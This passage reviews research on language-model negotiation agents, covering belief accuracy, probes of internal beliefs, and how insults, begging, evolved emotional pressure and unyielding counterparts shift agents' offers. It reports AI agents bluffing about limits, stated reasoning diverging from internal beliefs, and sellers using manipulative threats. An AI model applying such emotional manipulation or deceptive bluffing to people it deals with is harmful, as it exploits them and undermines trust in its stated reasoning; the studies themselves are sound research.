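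The counterpart never accepts a price beyond its limit. Within that limit, it is more likely to accept as the offer improves or the deadline approaches, and if it is urgent. When it makes a counter-offer, it moves part of the way from its last price to its limit. Urgency and a conciliatory stance increase this fraction, but a large concession by the agent reduces it. For example, a seller at $60 with a limit of $40 asks for $56 next if the fraction is 20%. If the buyer has just jumped towards it and the fraction falls to 5%, the seller asks for $59. (The program also adds some random noise.)

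An agent that concedes a lot to earn goodwill therefore gets less back, especially from an aggressive counterpart. The researchers varied how strongly the counterpart reacts and what its messages reveal, to create six kinds:

| Counterpart | What its offers mainly depend on | What its messages reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Its own type | Its true stance |
| Taciturn | Its own type | Nothing |
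| Expressive | The agent's recent moves | Its true stance |
| Strategic | The agent's recent moves | Nothing |
| Stochastic | Both, with a lot of noise | Weak, unreliable hints |
| Adversarial | The agent's recent moves, with a hardball response | Pressure |

The benchmark's four diagnostic axes are surplus, agreement, obedience to the rules and the agent's own limit, and the accuracy of the beliefs that agents report along with their offers. Belief error averages the errors on reservation price, urgency and stance, with zero being perfect. These are the results for all 13 models, from the most accurate beliefs to the least:

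| Model | Belief error | Surplus share over all feasible cases |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.212 | 60.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.218 | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.222 | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.228 | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.228 | 60.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.229 | 66.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.236 | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.237 | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.242 | 53.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.247 | 52.2% |
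| GPT-4o-mini | 0.251 | 18.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.260 | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.271 | 63.9% |

The accuracy of a model's beliefs is a poor predictor of how much surplus it captures. Grok has the most accurate beliefs but ranks ninth on surplus, while Gemma and Gemini have the least accurate beliefs and rank fourth and fifth. GPT-4o-mini's beliefs are slightly more accurate than Gemma's, but it captures less than a third of the surplus that Gemma does.

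The three programs that concede at fixed rates captured 27%, 29% and 39% of the surplus. Twelve of the models captured more than all three programs, while GPT-4o-mini captured less than the weakest.

The agents also learned little about the counterpart, even though they had more evidence in each round. For every frontier model, the error in reported beliefs stayed flat or increased over ten rounds, with stance contributing the most.

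All 13 models did worse when the counterpart's messages revealed its stance. Candid and Taciturn counterparts follow the same pricing rules, as do Expressive and Strategic ones, so agents should do at least as well with the extra information. The loss ranged from about 1% of the bargaining range for GPT-5.4 to 6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok (an appendix puts GPT-5.5 at 7%) and was statistically clear for nine models. Because tone never affects the counterpart's price, the loss must come from how the agents respond to it. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the agents to concede too much and hostile ones made them brittle.

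Most models captured the least from the Adversarial counterpart, but its rules make it a tougher opponent for anyone, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent handled the pressure badly. The Stochastic counterpart lowered scores less than one might expect from its noisy prices and messages.

Ten of the 13 models also did slightly worse against counterparts whose offers depended mainly on their type, even though accurate inference should help most there. The differences were at most 3% of the bargaining range, and no individual model's was statistically clear. The two groups of counterparts follow different pricing rules, which could explain some of the gap.

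When the researchers replaced the artificial prices with Amazon listings, the 11 models they retested kept roughly the same ranking. The loss from revealing messages shrank for all 11, probably because agents could rely on the product's usual price, but the disadvantage against type-driven counterparts grew for ten.

### Supplying the correct belief

Because Zhang and colleagues wrote the counterpart's rules, they could calculate exactly what an ideal reasoner would believe after each round. They ran some agents normally, then gave them these correct probabilities, and then told them the counterpart's true type. They compared the results with those of a calculated best policy. The table shows how much of the gap between the agent's normal result and the best policy each step closed, with the last column worked out from the other two where needed:

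| Model | Given the correct probabilities | Then told the true type | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

A negative number in the last column means the agent beat the calculated policy. This is possible because the policy never learns the true type and uses a simplified grid of possible beliefs.

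The first column is the most informative because it compares each model with the best policy using the same probabilities about the counterpart. Claude Opus 4.7 closed only 1% of the gap, and no model closed more than 18%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from how the models chose offers. However, the best policy also uses the counterpart's rules, such as how a large concession affects its next offer. The language models were not given these rules, so part of the shortfall comes from missing information rather than poor use of what they had.

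The models also differ in what information about a counterpart they can use. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok matched the best policy when they were told the counterpart's true type. They could use a definite fact, such as a limit of $40, but gained little from a range of likely limits. GPT-4o-mini barely improved even when it was told the type. Similar gaps appear when agents estimate how far to trust a counterpart but don't use the estimate, or when they fail to improve over 20 repeated negotiations.

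### Whether stated beliefs are real beliefs

The belief scores in both studies come from what agents write, which may differ from the information inside the model. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares the two in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played simple two-action games, a small version of poker, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player hides its identity. In each game the player has to infer something hidden, such as an opponent's strategy or card, though none of the games involves bargaining.

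To find a model's internal beliefs, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the hidden fact from the numbers in the language model's middle layers just before it acts. They also asked the model directly. The probe was more accurate than the model's answers in four of five tasks. In the fifth, the researchers had to use a cruder method of reading the internal state.

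A probe might solve the problem itself instead of finding the model's answer. To check, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor on the raw facts in the prompt. This predictor estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, which mostly requires counting past moves. It did little better than chance on facts that require more calculation. The models had therefore computed information that they did not report accurately.

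Even the internal beliefs became less reliable as the games went on. Suppose a stubborn seller rejects a certain offer 80% of the time and a flexible one rejects it 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each rejection should double the odds that the seller is stubborn. Early in the two-action games, Llama's internal beliefs moved by about the right amount, but later they moved too little. By round 10, the correlation between the models' updates and the correct ones had fallen below half its initial value. The first and latest moves were also more accessible in Llama's internal state than those in between. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating early and late and defecting in the middle.

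The step from belief to action was weaker still. In the two-action games, Llama closed only 34% of the gap between random play and the best possible play. A best response to its own internal belief would have closed 96% of the remaining gap. Across the three models, best responses to internal beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. The 95% figure overstates the problem because it counts gains of any size. Even a model that chooses the right action with 99% probability would gain slightly by choosing it every time.

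Writing the internal belief into the prompt changed the models' actions considerably but did not reliably raise their payoffs. Changing the belief directly inside the model had a weaker effect. In the two-action games, it moved the model's choices in the intended direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models were also biased towards whichever action had the label "A", although the label was irrelevant to strategy.

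These models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning in writing first. Negotiating agents usually do reason first, so they may act on their beliefs more consistently. Newer models also do better. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action mostly closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three, and a price negotiation offers far more choices than three.

A model's stated reasoning is therefore weak evidence of what it knows and of why it made an offer. It may have information that it doesn't report, or it may state a correct belief without basing its offer on it. This matters most for the belief scores in TERMS-Bench, where an error that stays flat over ten rounds could reflect poor reporting as well as poor inference. It matters less when researchers supply the information. In the car sale, the informed sellers had the buyer's priorities in their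 instructions, so the finding that they failed to profit holds even if their written reasoning is unreliable.

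## Aggressive and emotional counterparts

Insults and pleas do not change what a deal is worth. A buyer with a budget of $56 gains $6 from paying $50, whether the seller is polite, furious or in tears. In programs like those of Faratin and colleagues, a formula sets the price, so the wording of a message cannot affect it. A language model uses the same process to produce both its words and its price, and bases them on the whole conversation, including the tone. An angry message may therefore lead to a larger concession even when it contains no new facts.

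The tests with Zhang and colleagues' programmed counterpart are the clearest evidence that tone alone can cost an agent money. In most other experiments, the effects of tone are harder to separate from those of tactics, because a model told to be hostile may also make tougher offers.

### Why tone might change an offer

One possible cause is that language models are trained to be agreeable. Developers tune them on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to prefer replies that are helpful and accommodating. An agent trained this way may treat an angry counterpart like a dissatisfied customer and offer more to calm it down.

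Another explanation is imitation. Models learn from human writing, in which people often give in to someone who is angry or help someone who begs. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) favour this explanation in *EvoEmo*. They argue that emotional words in the training text appear alongside particular stances and actions, so an expression of frustration steers the model's reply.

The agent may also treat insistence as evidence of how far the counterpart can move. This can be sensible, because a seller who gets angry at an offer of $45 may have a cost close to $45. But a seller with a cost of $30 can act just as angry, so the agent makes a mistake if it gives the anger too much weight.

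Experiments could distinguish these causes. Comparing a model before and after tuning on human ratings would show how much the tuning contributes. If the buyer knew the seller's true cost, the seller's anger would reveal nothing more about it, so any extra concessions must have another cause. Long and colleagues ran neither test, nor did Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* or Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. The experiments in those last two papers provide much of the other evidence on tone.

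Bianchi and colleagues found concessions that are hard to explain as a response to information. In one game, GPT-4 offered a fair split of its money and the weaker GPT-3.5 replied with an impossible trade. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice but ended up offering most of the money. In another test, buyers valued an item at about ten times what it had cost the seller. They countered the seller's opening price with a higher one 41% of the time, compared with 11% for ordinary buyers, and telling them to be self-interested made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 treats meeting in the middle as a requirement of negotiation. This looks like a tendency to accommodate, which could come from either human text or later tuning.

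### Insults and begging in three games

Bianchi and colleagues ran these tests on NegotiationArena, a platform where language models play three games. In the resource exchange, one player starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, the other starts with the reverse, and each tries to finish with as many units as possible. In the ultimatum game, one player has $100, and the two must agree on a split or both get nothing. The classic version allows a single offer, but here the players can make counter-offers. In the third game, a seller and a buyer haggle over an item that costs the seller 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer.

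To study tone, the researchers used GPT-4 for both players and gave the second player either a hostile or a desperate persona. They told the hostile version that it was "cunning and sly" and should humiliate and insult its opponent. They told the desperate version to fake desperation and beg. Each version played each game 80 times against a GPT-4 player with no persona.

The paper's main result is that pretending to be desperate raised payoffs by 20%. The change was most striking in the ultimatum game. Without a persona, the second player almost never got more than half of the $100, but with the hostile persona it got more than the first player 82% of the time. The second player had no private cost in this game for its insults to reveal. At most, they suggested that it would rather get nothing than accept a small share.

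However, the 82% excludes ties, which include failed negotiations because both players get nothing. With failed negotiations included, the hostile player averaged about $49, much the same as without the persona. Its results fell into two groups, large shares and nothing. For example, a player that averages $65 when it reaches a deal would average about $49 overall if it reached one 75% of the time. The $49 average does not fit the paper's statement that both personas raised the average payoff in every game.

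The personas may also have changed the players' demands as well as their tone, so some of the gains could come from tougher demands. The hostile player's instructions included planning to get more than its opponent, and a player pretending to be desperate may ask for more too.

Extreme demands can work even without insults or arguments. In the sales between copies of GPT-4, the final price tended to rise with the seller's opening price, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Each new offer also tended to fall near the midpoint of the previous two. Suppose a buyer who has offered $30 always splits the difference. If the seller asks for $56, the buyer's next offer is $43. If the seller asks for $80 instead, the buyer's next offer is $55, which is $12 higher.

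But GPT-4 sometimes rejected low offers in a separate test with 10 units to divide. In the classic ultimatum game, it accepted almost any positive amount. The researchers then added a turn, so that GPT-4 made the first offer and had to accept or reject the other player's counteroffer. In this version, it was less likely to accept smaller shares, even though rejecting them left it with nothing. A greedy counterpart can therefore lose a deal even when the agent has no better alternative.

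### Evolving a sequence of emotions

The personas in NegotiationArena stay the same throughout a game. Long and colleagues tested whether a buyer could do better by changing its emotion from turn to turn. Their method, EvoEmo, uses seven states: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. An emotional policy is mainly a table of 49 probabilities for moving from each state to another or staying in the same one. Before each turn, the program uses the table to draw the next emotion and adds a line such as "You feel angry" to the buyer's instructions. The language model then writes the message.

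The program finds good policies by a process modelled on natural selection. It starts with a population of random policies and has each one negotiate. A policy that fails to reach a deal scores zero. Otherwise, leaving out a constant multiplier, its score is:

Score = savings / (1 + log(rounds))

Savings are the fraction of the gap between the asking price and the seller's cost that the buyer keeps. If a seller with a cost of $30 asks for $70, a deal at $54 gives savings of 16/40, or 0.4. With natural logarithms, that deal scores 0.143 if it takes six rounds and 0.121 if it takes ten.

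The program copies the best policies unchanged into the next generation. It builds the rest from other policies, choosing those with higher scores more often. Each policy has a set of emotion sequences, such as neutral, angry, angry, sad. The program cuts sequences from two parent policies at a random point and joins the pieces, then occasionally replaces an emotion at random. It counts the transitions between emotions in the new sequences to update the transition probabilities. If anger occurs ten times and sadness follows it six times, the estimate for that transition is (6 + 1)/(10 + 7), or 41%. The added 1 and 7 keep transitions that have not occurred from getting a probability of zero. The program then blends this estimate with the old probability.

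The researchers tested the policies on 20 classified ads from Craigslist. GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each played buyer and seller, in nine pairings. The sellers had no emotional instructions. For comparison, the researchers also tested buyers without emotional instructions and buyers that kept one emotion throughout.

The evolved policies produced the largest savings in all nine pairings. They also reached deals nearly every time and in fewer rounds than the other buyers. In a test of the training process, savings rose from 11% of the seller's initial price after one generation to 42% after five. The success rate rose from 90% to 100%, and five more generations did not increase savings further.

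Buyers who expressed constant anger or disgust often got better prices than buyers who expressed no emotion, but negative emotions also led to more failed talks than positive ones. Among the sellers, GPT-5-mini conceded more to anger and disgust, and sadness and fear had little effect on it, while DeepSeek was more susceptible to sadness and fear. Gemini hardly responded to any constant negative emotion, although the evolved policies still got better prices from it. All three models learned from large amounts of human text, so imitation alone does not easily explain why they react differently.

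These results probably overstate how well the policies would work elsewhere. The researchers evolved each policy against particular sellers and then tested it on the same sellers. Picking the best of many policies also favors lucky ones. A fairer test would use new sellers and new listings.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the seller's reaction to emotion. Telling the buyer model that it feels angry may make it bid lower, just as telling a model to be cunning may make it demand more. To isolate the effect of tone, the researchers would have to vary the tone while keeping the buyer's offers the same.

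The paper also reports that EvoEmo taught sellers manipulative tactics, such as threatening to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds. But the method as described optimises only the buyer, so it does not explain how the sellers could have learned these tactics, though they may well have used them.

### A competition that favoured warmth

The MIT competition, run by Vaccaro and colleagues, provides contrary evidence from 180,098 negotiations. MIT Sloan (2026) announced the study's publication in *PNAS* in June 2026, and the 2025 preprint gives detailed results. The 278 participants wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. In the first round, 254 agents negotiated the price of a table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a chair.

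OpenAI's GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing empathy, while dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests. The same instructions could score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the instructions, and those ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

In all four exercises, warmer agents earned more on average when failed talks counted, because they reached more deals. Among completed deals, they earned significantly less in three exercises and about the same in the fourth.

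Dominant agents got better terms in completed deals over the chair and the employment contract. The researchers also say in the preprint that dominance increases the risk of failure, but in their regressions it had no significant effect on the deal rate in any of the four exercises. They infer the risk from the fact that dominant agents had longer conversations and longer conversations more often ended without a deal. But a conversation may run long because the two sides are already failing to agree.

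The distinction matters because aggressive agents are usually both dominant and cold. In these data, colder agents reached fewer deals, while firmer agents sometimes got better terms.

Three conversations about the chair illustrate the difference. The seller could return the chair to a shop for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one there for $120, so both would gain from a sale at any price in between.

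"The Art of the Deal", the ruthless agent that others routinely walked away from, scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. As the seller, it opened at $150, mocked the buyer's offers and refused to go below $140. It turned down $125, which would have earned it $85 more than returning the chair. The buyer left and went to the shop.

This buyer may have left because of the price rather than the insults. The price alone was reason enough to leave, since $140 was $20 more than the shop charged. An equally rude seller might still have made the sale by accepting $120.

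Friendly pressure can lead to capitulation too. "Therapist 2.0", which scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, was instructed to build rapport, ask questions and open with an extreme price. It also opened at $150, but it came down in small steps while complimenting the buyer, and sold the chair for $126 with a small cushion. Unless the cushion was worth at least $6, the buyer did worse than it would have at the shop.

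"Mr. Nice Guy" had the same warmth score but only 20 for dominance. It asked for $100. The buyer mentioned that the shop charged $120, but the agent still offered to "meet in the middle" at $90 and eventually sold the chair for $80.

The competition does not prove that warmth caused the better results, because participants chose their own instructions and the warmer ones may have been better in other ways, such as telling the agent to ask more questions. Warmth and dominance together explained no more than about 1% of the variation in payoffs. "NegoMate", the agent that earned the most points in the two contract negotiations, had instructions to work out its goals, its limit and the other side's priorities before making an offer.

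Many participants drew the opposite lesson during the competition. Among the 157 who entered both rounds, agents became colder and more dominant on average after the first round's results.

### When aggression pays

The findings fit together if aggression improves the terms of a deal but makes a deal less likely. An agent's expected gain is then:

Expected gain = deal rate × gain from a deal + (1 − deal rate) × gain from the outside option

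Take a seller with a cost of $30 and a buyer with a budget of $56, and suppose for now that neither has an outside option. A polite seller gets $43 and closes 90% of its negotiations. A hostile seller gets $50 when it closes:

| Seller | Deal rate | Gain from a deal | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 90% | $13 | $11.70 |
| Hostile, buyer rarely leaves | 85% | $20 | $17.00 |
| Hostile, buyer often leaves | 50% | $20 | $10.00 |

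Hostility increases the seller's average profit as long as the deal rate stays above 11.70/20, or 58.5%. If the buyer can get the same product elsewhere for $48, it should refuse $50 every time, and the hostile seller would earn nothing.

The seller's own outside option can make aggression worthwhile again. Suppose the seller can sell to someone else for $40 if the talks fail, for a gain of $10. The polite seller now expects 0.9 × $13 + 0.1 × $10, or $12.70, while the hostile seller expects $15 even if half its buyers leave.

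Jared Curhan, one of the researchers behind the competition, similarly says in Walsh's article *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives to a deal, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

The competition's regressions allow a rough version of the same calculation for the chair. With W for warmth and D for dominance, the estimates are:

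Deal rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.11 + 0.01W + 0.003D))

Gain from a deal = $34.84 − $0.02W + $0.08D

Here are the predictions for agents with the same scores as the three sellers:

| Scores like those of | Warmth | Dominance | Deal rate | Gain from a deal | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist 2.0 | 95 | 85 | 79% | $39.70 | $31.30 |
| Mr. Nice Guy | 95 | 20 | 75% | $34.50 | $26.00 |
| The Art of the Deal | 0 | 100 | 60% | $42.80 | $25.70 |

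These are averages for agents of each type, and the published coefficients are heavily rounded. The gap between the last two rows is too small to mean anything. But the ruthless type, which gets the best terms, loses so many deals that it earns less than the type that is both warm and firm.

The size of that penalty may depend on the model. GPT-4o-mini agents failed to agree in 32% of the chair negotiations, although a profitable deal was always possible, so there was a lot of room for warmth to raise the agreement rate. The evolved buyers in EvoEmo reached a deal almost every time, so their emotional pressure lost them few deals. If an agent keeps negotiating until it gets any profitable deal, its counterpart has little reason to be less aggressive.

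All these experiments also involved single encounters. The competition's second-best agent at claiming value, "Inject+Voss", ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. Such tactics could hurt a company in later negotiations with the same suppliers, and a calculation based on one deal doesn't include that harm.

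## Counterparts who refuse to move

A counterpart can put pressure on an agent just by repeating one price. Suppose the cologne seller asks for $50 and rejects every lower bid. A buyer with a $56 budget gains $6 by accepting, but it could gain more by holding out if the seller is bluffing. A seller that could accept less therefore has good reason to pretend that $50 is its minimum.

### Why a fixed position can win concessions

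In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that negotiators can gain by giving up their own freedom to concede. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. If the buyer just says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has little reason to believe him. So the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. The seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

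The bet works only if the seller knows about and understands it. Otherwise the buyer has limited his own options and gained nothing. The bet also fails if the seller has already made a similar commitment to $19,000. Schelling imagines two parties who bargain by letter, each signing a binding offer before the other's arrives. If the offers are incompatible, there is no sale, even though many prices would have suited both.

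A company can also commit itself by sending an agent that cannot change its instructions and letting the other side see them. Software agents seem well suited to this, but in most of the experiments with language models, each agent's instructions are private. If a seller writes "I'm not authorised to go below $50", the buyer cannot check whether that is true.

Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, builds on Schelling's idea with a model in which parties can commit because conceding would hurt them. A union leader who promises members $2 an hour, for example, may lose the job for accepting less. A language model in a one-off test has no members to answer to and no reputation to protect, so only its instructions keep it from conceding.

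Schelling also describes how to loosen the other side's commitment by giving it an excuse to concede. A seller that has sworn never to go below $50 a bottle might sell two for $90, because it can still say its price for one bottle hasn't changed. The buyers that Liu and colleagues tested could not try this because they were negotiating only the price of a single item.

### Imitating an inflexible party

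Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, model negotiations in which neither side can tell whether the other is inflexible or only pretending to be. A few parties are inflexible. They always demand the same share, accept any offer that gives them at least that much, and reject everything else. The other parties are flexible but can imitate them by making the same demands. Once the two sides have made incompatible demands, each waits for the other to give in.

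Suppose the seller, whose cost is $30, insists on $50 and the buyer insists on $40. Both know how much there is to divide, and each day of delay reduces the value of a deal by about 10%. If the buyer gives in, it gains $6, so a day's wait costs it about $0.60. If the seller gives in instead, the buyer gains an extra $10. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the seller gives in at a rate of at least 6% a day:

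Seller's rate of giving in = buyer's discount rate × buyer's gain from giving in / gap between demands = 0.10 × 6 / 10 = 0.06

The seller gets $10 by giving in, so waiting a day costs about $1. Waiting is worthwhile only if the buyer gives in at a rate of at least 10% a day. In equilibrium, each side gives in at exactly the rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in.

Because only flexible parties ever give in, each day of refusal makes real inflexibility more likely. If 5% of buyers and 5% of sellers are inflexible, the buyer's reputation would reach certainty after ln(20)/0.10, or about 30 days. The seller's would take ln(20)/0.06, or about 50. But the two have to reach certainty together, because a flexible party gives in as soon as it is sure that the other never will. The seller makes up the difference by giving in immediately 70% of the time. If it is still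 asking for $50 after that, the chances that each side is inflexible develop as follows:

| Day | Seller is inflexible | Buyer is inflexible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 5% |
| 10 | 30% | 14% |
| 20 | 55% | 37% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

Other things being equal, a larger demand makes a bluff weaker because the other side loses less by waiting. The seller is in the weaker position here because it demands more, leaving the buyer only $6.

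Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested the model in a laboratory experiment, also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*. Participants imitated inflexible parties, as the theory predicts, but they made aggressive demands too often and, like language model agents, held out for too long.

Language models also pretend to be inflexible. In one run of the cologne sale, the buyer that Liu and colleagues had trained to bargain bid $10, then $25, then $30. With the last bid it wrote "I can go no higher", although its budget was $56. The seller accepted, noting in its private reasoning that the buyer had capped its offer.

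### When to hold out

The buyer facing a $50 price can calculate whether to refuse it. Suppose that a bluffing seller would drop to $44 after a refusal. A truly fixed seller would end the talks with probability q and otherwise leave the $50 offer open. If p is the probability that the seller is fixed, the buyer's expected gains are:

Accept now = $6

Hold out once = (1 − p) × $12 + p × (1 − q) × $6

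Holding out is better when p is below 1/(1 + q):

| Chance that a fixed seller leaves (q) | Hold out if p is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 100% | 50% |

With q at 25%, the buyer should refuse even if it thinks there is a 75% chance that the seller is fixed, because three out of four fixed sellers keep the offer open after a refusal. On the last turn, however, a buyer that bids $44 is certain to lose the deal if the seller is fixed. It should then accept if it thinks the seller is more than 50% likely to be fixed, so a buyer should generally be more willing to accept as the deadline approaches.

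The threshold also depends on how much the buyer could gain or lose. With q at 25%, it falls from 80% to 40% if a bluffing seller would drop only to $49, because the buyer then risks $6 to gain $1. If instead the buyer could get the same cologne elsewhere for $52, losing the deal would cost it only $2, and the threshold rises from 80% to 92%.

The buyer can yield too soon to a bluff or hold out too long against a fixed price, and each error costs $6 in this example. A firmer agent makes the first error less often but the second more often, so it does better only if it can tell whether the seller is bluffing.

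Refusing repeatedly gives the buyer some evidence about whether the seller is bluffing. Suppose a bluffing seller gives in half the time after each refusal, a fixed seller leaves a quarter of the time, and the buyer initially considers the two equally likely. Each time the seller stays and repeats $50, the odds that it is fixed rise by a factor of 0.75/0.5, or 1.5. Another refusal is worthwhile while those odds are below 0.5/0.25, or 2 to 1. The odds start at 1 and rise to 1.5 after the first refusal and 2.25 after the second, so the buyer should refuse twice and then pay $50.

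A buyer that follows this rule will still lose some good deals, because the right decision given the information it has can turn out badly. A single failed negotiation is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent reasons.

### Begging, insulting and unyielding sellers

Besides a seller that begs and one that insults, Liu and colleagues created one told to "refuse almost every offer the other player makes" and not to budge until it got the maximum for itself. The same Qwen3-30B model played all three.

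The researchers tested 16 buyers, including the one they had trained. Most faced each seller 512 times, four times for each of 128 products. Each cell in the table lists, in order, the buyer's average score, its surplus share with failed talks counted as zero, and its deal rate. A buyer loses a full point from its score when it offers more than its budget.

| Buyer | Begging seller | Insulting seller | Unyielding seller |
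|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct, trained | 0.695 / 70% / 77% | 0.499 / 50% / 73% | 0.117 / 13.3% / 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.380 / 42% / 89% | 0.227 / 24% / 64% | 0.026 / 3.4% / 6.6% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.345 / 40% / 86% | 0.188 / 21% / 62% | 0.004 / 1.2% / 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.290 / 34% / 83% | 0.067 / 11% / 63% | −0.069 / 0.8% / 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.283 / 29% / 83% | 0.073 / 10% / 58% | −0.019 / 0.7% / 3.7% |
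| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning | 0.226 / 34% / 72% | 0.035 / 7% / 42% | −0.031 / 0.4% / 1.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, no reasoning | 0.171 / 33% / 69% | 0.021 / 7% / 40% | −0.026 / 0.3% / 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no thinking | 0.162 / 28% / 77% | 0.061 / 11% / 53% | −0.059 / 1.0% / 4.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.053 / 16% / 71% | −0.345 / 2% / 25% | −0.523 / 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.043 / 15% / 73% | −0.017 / 4% / 43% | −0.037 / 0.2% / 1.8% |
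| Qwen3-30B-Instruct, untrained | −0.017 / 15% / 59% | −0.158 / 4% / 35% | −0.369 / 0.0% / 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | −0.040 / 14% / 53% | −0.093 / 4% / 28% | −0.068 / 0.0% / 0.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | −0.042 / 7% / 59% | −0.126 / 1% / 27% | −0.215 / 0.2% / 0.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | −0.159 / 4% / 48% | −0.532 / 1% / 17% | −0.713 / 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.184 / 8% / 36% | −0.377 / 2% / 11% | −0.177 / 0.0% / 0.2% |
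| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | −0.198 / 11% / 44% | −0.312 / 3% / 19% | −0.318 / 0.0% / 1.0% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, and some of them conflict with its main results table. For GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, the main table lists scores of −0.001 against the unyielding seller and 0.126 against the insulting one, while the appendix lists 0.026 and 0.227. The tables also disagree on GPT-5.4's scores without reasoning in these two tests. The margins of error in the appendix imply that GPT-5.4 had only 256 negotiations in each test, so the two tables may come from different runs. The trained buyer ranks first and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning second in both tables.

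The paper also says that its surplus shares cover only completed deals, but this cannot be right for the trained buyer against the unyielding seller. With a 40% deal rate and a 13.3% share in each deal, the buyer could have scored at most 0.053, less than half its actual score, so the average must include failed talks. Dividing the 13.3% by the deal rate gives a share of about 33% in the deals the buyer closed, or a price of about $47 in the $56/$30 example, which means the seller was less unyielding than its instructions suggest.

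Begging by the seller made little difference to GPT-5.4's score. With high reasoning, the model scored 0.402 against an ordinary seller and 0.380 against a begging one, a difference well within the margin of error. That it did almost as badly without the begging counts against Liu and colleagues' explanation that such models get weak results because of "artificial empathy". The trained buyer's score fell by more, from 0.766 to 0.695, as its deal rate dropped from 92% to 77%.

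The unyielding seller lowered scores the most for nearly every buyer. Against this seller, the trained buyer closed 205 of 512 negotiations (40.0%), and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning closed 17 of 256 (6.6%). No buyer except the trained one closed more than about 8%.

The trained buyer's surplus share was over eight times that of the best other model according to the paper's main text, but nearly four times according to its appendix. Both ratios make the difference sound larger than it was, since the trained buyer led GPT-5.4 with high reasoning by only 0.09 to 0.12 points against the unyielding seller, compared with 0.32 against the begging one.

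Some weaker buyers went over their own limits when the seller wouldn't move. This table shows how often buyers offered more than their budget:

| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct, trained | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct, untrained | 10.4% | 7.8% | 18.9% | 36.7% |
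| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.6% | 10.2% | 36.9% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 25.4% | 16.8% | 53.3% | 70.5% |

An offer above budget is a clear failure whatever the seller's real position is. The same stubborn seller can also lead models to opposite errors. Llama usually gave in and exceeded its budget, while GPT-5.4 never did and almost always ended without a deal.

### Deadlock or a sound exit

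GPT-5.4's score of about zero against the unyielding seller is harder to judge. A buyer scores zero if it quits, runs out of turns, or pays its full budget. If the cologne seller insists on the $70 list price, a buyer with $56 can't score above zero, however low the seller's cost is.

The seller agreed to a price that was profitable for the trained buyer in 40% of their negotiations, so the other buyers probably missed some deals. But the trained buyer had practised against the same Qwen model without the added paragraph, and may have learned what that model tends to accept. The remaining 60% may include both deadlocks and negotiations in which no buyer could have got a deal.

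A buyer with a better outside option can also be right to leave when the seller's price is within budget. Fanning (2022), in *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*, analysed bargaining in which the buyer has such an option and either side may be committed to a fixed price. In equilibrium, the buyer sometimes takes the outside option, so rational parties can fail to agree.

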